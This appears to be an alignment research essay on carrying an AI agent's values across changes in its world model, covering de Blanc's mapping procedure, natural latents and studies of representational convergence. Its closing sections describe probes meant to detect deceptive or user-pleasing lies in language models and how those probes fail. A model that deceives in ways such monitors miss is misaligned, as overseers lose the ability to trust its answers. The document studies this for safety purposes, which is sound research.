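### Three kinds of change

In a refinement, one old state becomes several. Jade turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so an agent that buys jade for a collector now needs a score for each. In a merger, several old states become one. An agent that gave 5 points for photographing the morning star and 1 for photographing the evening star needs a single score once it learns that both are Venus.

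In a replacement, the new model keeps none of the old terms. Doctors once blamed disease on miasma, or bad air. Richard Ngo, in *Science-informed normativity* (2022), lists miasma as a concept that science has replaced with bacteria. An agent told to keep a hospital free of miasma has to decide whether that now means removing smells or killing bacteria. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, similarly distinguishes simple reductions, properties that different materials can realize, and incommensurable models.

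### De Blanc's procedure

De Blanc works with models that have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the state changes, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on the new state. For each action x, the matrix Tˣ holds the probabilities of moving between states. The matrix A holds the probability of each reading in each state. The old model has T₀ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ and A₁. Both models have the same possible actions and readings.

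The procedure searches for two probabilistic maps. M gives each new state a probability distribution over old states, and M′ gives each old state a distribution over new ones. The maps may depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of the states. If the two models have nearly the same structure, the maps should be nearly one-to-one.

A good pair of maps lets either model stand in for the other. To predict an action's result in the new model, one can translate the current state into the old model with M, apply the action there, and translate back with M′. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the translated states should also give the right sensor readings. De Blanc therefore chooses the maps that minimize

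Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ M′T₀ˣM) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀M) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ MT₁ˣM′) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁M′).

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the second set of probabilities predicts the first, added up over all starting states. (The paper's printed formula has an extra map in each sensor term, which the sizes of the matrices rule out, but its prose describes the terms as above.)

Values then carry over as averages. A new state's score is the sum of the old states' scores, weighted by the probabilities that M gives them:

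U₁(new state) = Σ M(old state | new state)·U₀(old state).

The paper's example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four locations. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points, found several local optima and kept the best. The last column of the table adds an invented goal that gives the old locations 1, 2, 3 and 4 points from left to right.

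| New location | Old location under M | Score, right-end goal | Score, invented goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) | 0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The agent should still go to the right end. Translating an old state into the new model and back returns the same state at least 85% of the time.

The fit is much worse in the middle. An agent that moves right from the third of the five locations reaches the fourth. Predicting the same move through the old model gives the fourth location a probability of only 36% and the right end 50%. This mismatch does no harm in the example, because the agent plans with the new model and uses M only for scoring. But a designer could treat such a large mismatch as a warning that a state has no clean translation.

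De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only finite models with fixed sensors and actions, and it takes too much computation for large ones. De Blanc leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths and models with more internal structure. He suggests that a programmer could write the utility function for one understandable model and have it translated to a family of others before switching the agent on. This helps only if the agent's later model belongs to that family.

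The paper doesn't discuss another problem, which is that the criterion fits predictions without considering what the agent values. Suppose two sealed boxes look and behave alike, and only one contains medicine that somebody needs. If the boxes play the same role in both models, a map that swaps them fits just as well as one that doesn't, and it sends the agent to the wrong box. The search also returns a best map even when every map is bad. In the hospital, the old model probably tied miasma to smells, so a map fitted to sensor readings might have the agent open windows instead of disinfecting.

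One could instead write the goal as a description and let the agent look for whatever matches it in each new model. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) considers a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent has to recognize John Smith and his health in a model it has learned for itself, and the paper warns that no variable in the model may match the description.

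### A split that only one theory notices

De Blanc's agent has one value function. An agent with several has to carry each of them over, and the same change in its model of the world can leave one untouched and another incomplete. In Ngo's example, two people who object to coercion come to think of themselves as made up of parts with different aims, and have to decide whether it is coercion when one part uses guilt to push the others. Ngo doubts that only one answer is reasonable, so two people who started with almost the same values could end up with very different ones.

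Suppose an AI assistant is trying to get someone to finish her tax return. It can lock her phone until she is done, quote a promise she made to herself, or send a plain reminder. These plans work 90%, 80% and 60% of the time. A results theory gives 10 points for a finished return, so the plans' expected scores are 9, 8 and 6. A non-coercion theory gives −10 to coercion and 0 to everything else. The assistant gives each theory a credence of one half.

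The AI's old model recorded only whether somebody else had coerced her. The new one splits "uncoerced" into "acting willingly" and "acting out of guilt", and the quoted promise works by making her feel guilty. The results theory values both cases equally. The non-coercion theory might value them differently, but its old form doesn't settle whether it should. Suppose there is an even chance that guilt should count as coercion.

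The assistant can let both parts inherit the old score of 0. It can average the possible scores, which gives the quoted promise −5. Or it can add new uncertainty by replacing the non-coercion theory with two versions, one scoring the promise at 0 and the other at −10, each with a credence of one quarter. For each option, the table shows the credence-weighted strength with which the non-coercion theory counts against quoting the promise instead of sending the reminder. The results theory favours the promise by 1 point on the shared scale and by 0.80 after variance normalization over the three plans.

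| | Weight against the promise, shared scale | Choice | Weight against, normalized | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherit | 0 | Promise | 0 | Promise |
| Average | 2.5 | Reminder | 0.61 | Promise |
| Open uncertainty | 2.5 | Reminder | 0.53 | Promise |

If new states inherit their values from the old ones, the non-coercion theory has no influence on the choice that the new distinction affects. De Blanc's procedure would have the same effect whenever the new model only subdivides old states, because each new state then maps to a single old one.

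On a shared scale, averaging the versions of a theory leads to the same choice as opening uncertainty over them, because a weighted sum doesn't depend on when one takes the average. Under normalization, the two can lead to different choices. Each version of the theory has a standard deviation of 4.71 over the three plans, but the averaged theory has one of only 4.08, so dividing by the standard deviation gives the averaged theory about 15% more influence. If the refinement also lengthens the list of options, that changes the variances too, as it did when a designer listed four grips separately.

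Leaving the uncertainty open also lets the assistant learn. If its developers could tell it whether guilt counts, it would quote the promise half the time, with an expected score of 4, and otherwise send the reminder, which scores 3. Its average score would be 3.5, compared with 3 if it didn't ask. An assistant that has fixed the score at −5 has no reason to ask. The difference matters most when the possible versions of a theory point in opposite directions, because averaging them makes something seem not to matter under the theory when it may matter a great deal.

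The new versions have to share the old theory's credence. If the assistant gave all three value functions a third each, credence in the objection to coercion would rise from one half to two-thirds just because someone had noticed an ambiguity. The method also becomes unwieldy, since each independent split doubles the number of versions. Inheriting is a sensible shortcut for distinctions that make no difference to value under any plausible version of any theory.

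### In whose model to define the values

A designer can define values in terms of the person's model of the world or the AI's. Suppose a hospital matron believes in miasma, the theory that foul-smelling air causes disease. If the AI adopts both her values and her model, her values don't need to be translated. But the AI then judges plans by her predictions, so it assigns no benefit to a disinfectant and no harm to a plan that spreads bacteria without producing a smell.

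The AI could translate a person's values into its own model of the world and use that model's better predictions. The translation would have to be right for nearly every course of events the AI could bring about, because the AI would favor outcomes that the translation wrongly rates highly, as happens when optimizing any proxy reward. Translation is hardest for concepts such as autonomy, which people use to judge events but which may help little in predicting them.

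The AI could instead learn her values from her behaviour, directly in its own model. But she airs the wards and doesn't wash her hands, so the AI will conclude that she likes draughts and doesn't mind infection unless it also models her mistaken beliefs, as Lang and Forré suggest. Those beliefs are framed in her concepts, so the AI would still need to translate between her concepts and its own.

### Which values survive

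Ngo thinks some values don't survive a better understanding of the world. The discussion under Ngo's post *Which values are stable under ontology shifts?* quotes two examples: it is hard to keep valuing "not betting" after realizing that everything is a kind of bet, or faith in God after ceasing to believe that God exists. Ngo suggests that happiness might also not make much sense once minds are completely understood.

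A commenter, Thane Ruthenis, objects that real values survive such changes. People kept valuing each other after learning that they were made of atoms. Believers who lose their faith may find that they had valued something that came with it, such as a sense of purpose, and can pursue that directly. Another commenter replies with the example of a robot that values only pleasant experiences and discovers that nothing in its universe has experiences. The answer in the thread is that the robot's values haven't changed and its universe is worthless by those values.

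That answer is consistent, but for an agent with several theories, it oddly makes one theory's influence vanish all at once. If the robot also has credence in a second theory and is certain that there are no experiences, the pleasure theory scores every option equally and drops out of its decisions. If the robot is only 99% sure, the pleasure theory's expected gaps shrink to a hundredth of their old size, but so does their standard deviation, so variance normalization restores the theory's full influence. A designer who wants the influence to fade gradually has to keep the old exchange rate when the model changes.

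One commenter argues that happiness is a genuine part of useful models of people, and that an AI that switched to models without it would be failing those people. This seems right from a designer's point of view, because a concept can be unnecessary for prediction and still be what people want the AI to protect.

In *Value systematization*, Ngo describes reformulating values as a trade-off between simplicity and preserving existing values. How hard it is to reformulate them depends on the change in the AI's model of the world. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong says that a car in a slightly different colour is obviously still a car, but that it isn't clear what to do when the ontology changes drastically.

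Larger translation errors aren't always more dangerous. If a translation scrambles the scores so thoroughly that no action affects them, the agent may do little, though it might gather resources in case it later finds a way to affect them. If its actions do affect the scrambled scores, it will pursue bizarre goals, and people have some chance of noticing. A translation that keeps the outline of the old goal but adds large errors may be worse, because the agent's behaviour still looks familiar. If the errors are small, some of the original goal's safeguards may still work.

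### Concepts that any good model would share

Carrying values over would be easier if capable learners tended to arrive at the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when one agent can be sure that its concept translates into another's. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's hidden variable must satisfy a condition called mediation, which means it accounts for everything the two observables have in common, so that X₁ and X₂ are independent given that variable.

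Alice's variable is a natural latent if it also meets a second condition, redundancy, which means that one can work it out from either X₁ or X₂ alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. Two distant parts of the gas have the same temperature, so measuring either part is enough to find it, and their detailed states are otherwise unrelated.

The theorem is that Alice's variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses, exactly when hers is a natural latent. The condition is sufficient because the information that X₁ and X₂ share has to pass through Bob's variable, and anything that can be read off X₁ alone and also off X₂ alone is part of that shared information. It is necessary because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable, so Alice's variable must be a function of each one separately. The result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

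This partly resolves de Blanc's opening example. If the quantum model makes the same predictions about the parts of the gas, it must still contain the temperature in some form, even though atoms are not among its basic objects.

But natural latents don't always exist, as Wentworth and Lorell point out. The theorem also applies only to observables on which the old and new models agree, and agents often change models because the new one predicts better. And people may value things that are not redundant in this way. For example, whether a payment is a gift or a bribe may depend on one private conversation that left no trace anywhere else.

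### What trained models have in common

Wentworth and Lorell consider convergence on shared concepts the default in practice. Part of their evidence is work by Huh and colleagues, whose Platonic Representation Hypothesis (2024) holds that neural networks develop increasingly similar internal representations as they improve, even if some learn from images and others from text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, even between models and the human brain, but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to.

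Koepke, Zverev and colleagues are more sceptical. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), they repeated a test in which an image model and a language model each pick the ten items most similar to a given item. The models shared 13.5% of their picks when choosing from 1,024 captioned images, but only 0.8% when choosing from 15 million. They agreed on broad categories but differed within them. Given a picture of a car, for instance, the image model might pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make.

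Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger networks can look more alike by chance, because they have more dimensions and more layers to compare. When they corrected for this by shuffling the items, similarity in overall structure largely disappeared. The networks still agreed about which items are neighbours, but no longer about the distances between them. The result on overall structure is still disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the correction itself can remove the overall similarity, and that the decline Koepke and colleagues reported comes at least partly from keeping the number of neighbours at ten while the items get closer together.

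Models can also resemble each other for reasons other than what they have learned about the world. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models scored 0.864 on a standard measure of similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612, which suggests that much of the resemblance comes from a shared architecture. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) found that networks in a better-performing group can resemble each other less than networks in a worse-performing one.

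How closely a model matches people matters more for carrying over human values. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared the mistakes that people and models make on distorted pictures. No model agreed with people nearly as well as people agree with each other. Models trained on both images and text did best overall, but the ranking of two other types of network reversed between moderate and severe distortion. A good match on one kind of unfamiliar picture therefore doesn't guarantee a good match on another.

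Training can improve the match. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) trained models on people's judgments of which of three objects is the odd one out. The models' representations moved closer to human brain activity, but their general ability fell slightly. The paper measured agreement with people's choices on 453,642 new triplets from the same task, which is a weaker test than measuring agreement in a new kind of situation.

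Honesty is a more direct test, because a designer might well want to carry it over. Researchers look for it with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The usual score is the chance that a probe ranks a random deceptive answer above a random honest one, so guessing gets 0.5. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five probes scored a perfect 1.0 on data like their training data, but the best scored only 0.722 on two new datasets combined. Most did very well on one of these, in which only the instructions showed whether an answer was deceptive, as in the training data. None scored above 0.706 on the other, in which the content of the answer was deceptive. A similar probe on a larger model had reached 0.964 on that dataset, so the problem may shrink with scale.

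Scale doesn't remove the problem, though. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) used the same larger model and found that probes transferred well among five types of truth but failed to detect lies told to please the user. One probe, trained on an unusual kind of lying, scored about 0.28 on the ordinary types, so it was wrong more often than right. The link between flattering lies and other falsehoods was also stronger in base models than in the chat models developers make from them, so further training had apparently changed how the models represent the concept.

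That last result most resembles an ontology change, because it follows models through training instead of comparing unrelated ones. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) likewise traced one model's concepts through several training stages and found the largest shift when developers first fine-tuned the base model on example answers. A designer who ties a value to an internal concept should therefore retest the connection after each stage.

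Successfully translating one model's representations into another's isn't enough either. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) found that the models' concepts may still not match. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) adds that two representations can agree on one set of inputs and differ on others, so any claim that they match applies only to the data used.

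These results support using a model's own concepts as a first draft of the translation, at least for familiar situations. They give much less reason to trust that draft in the unusual situations that an optimizer seeks out. Even a perfect match with human concepts would not fill in a missing value. If the assistant's new model represented "acting willingly" and "acting out of guilt" exactly as people do, somebody would still have to decide whether guilt counts as coercion.
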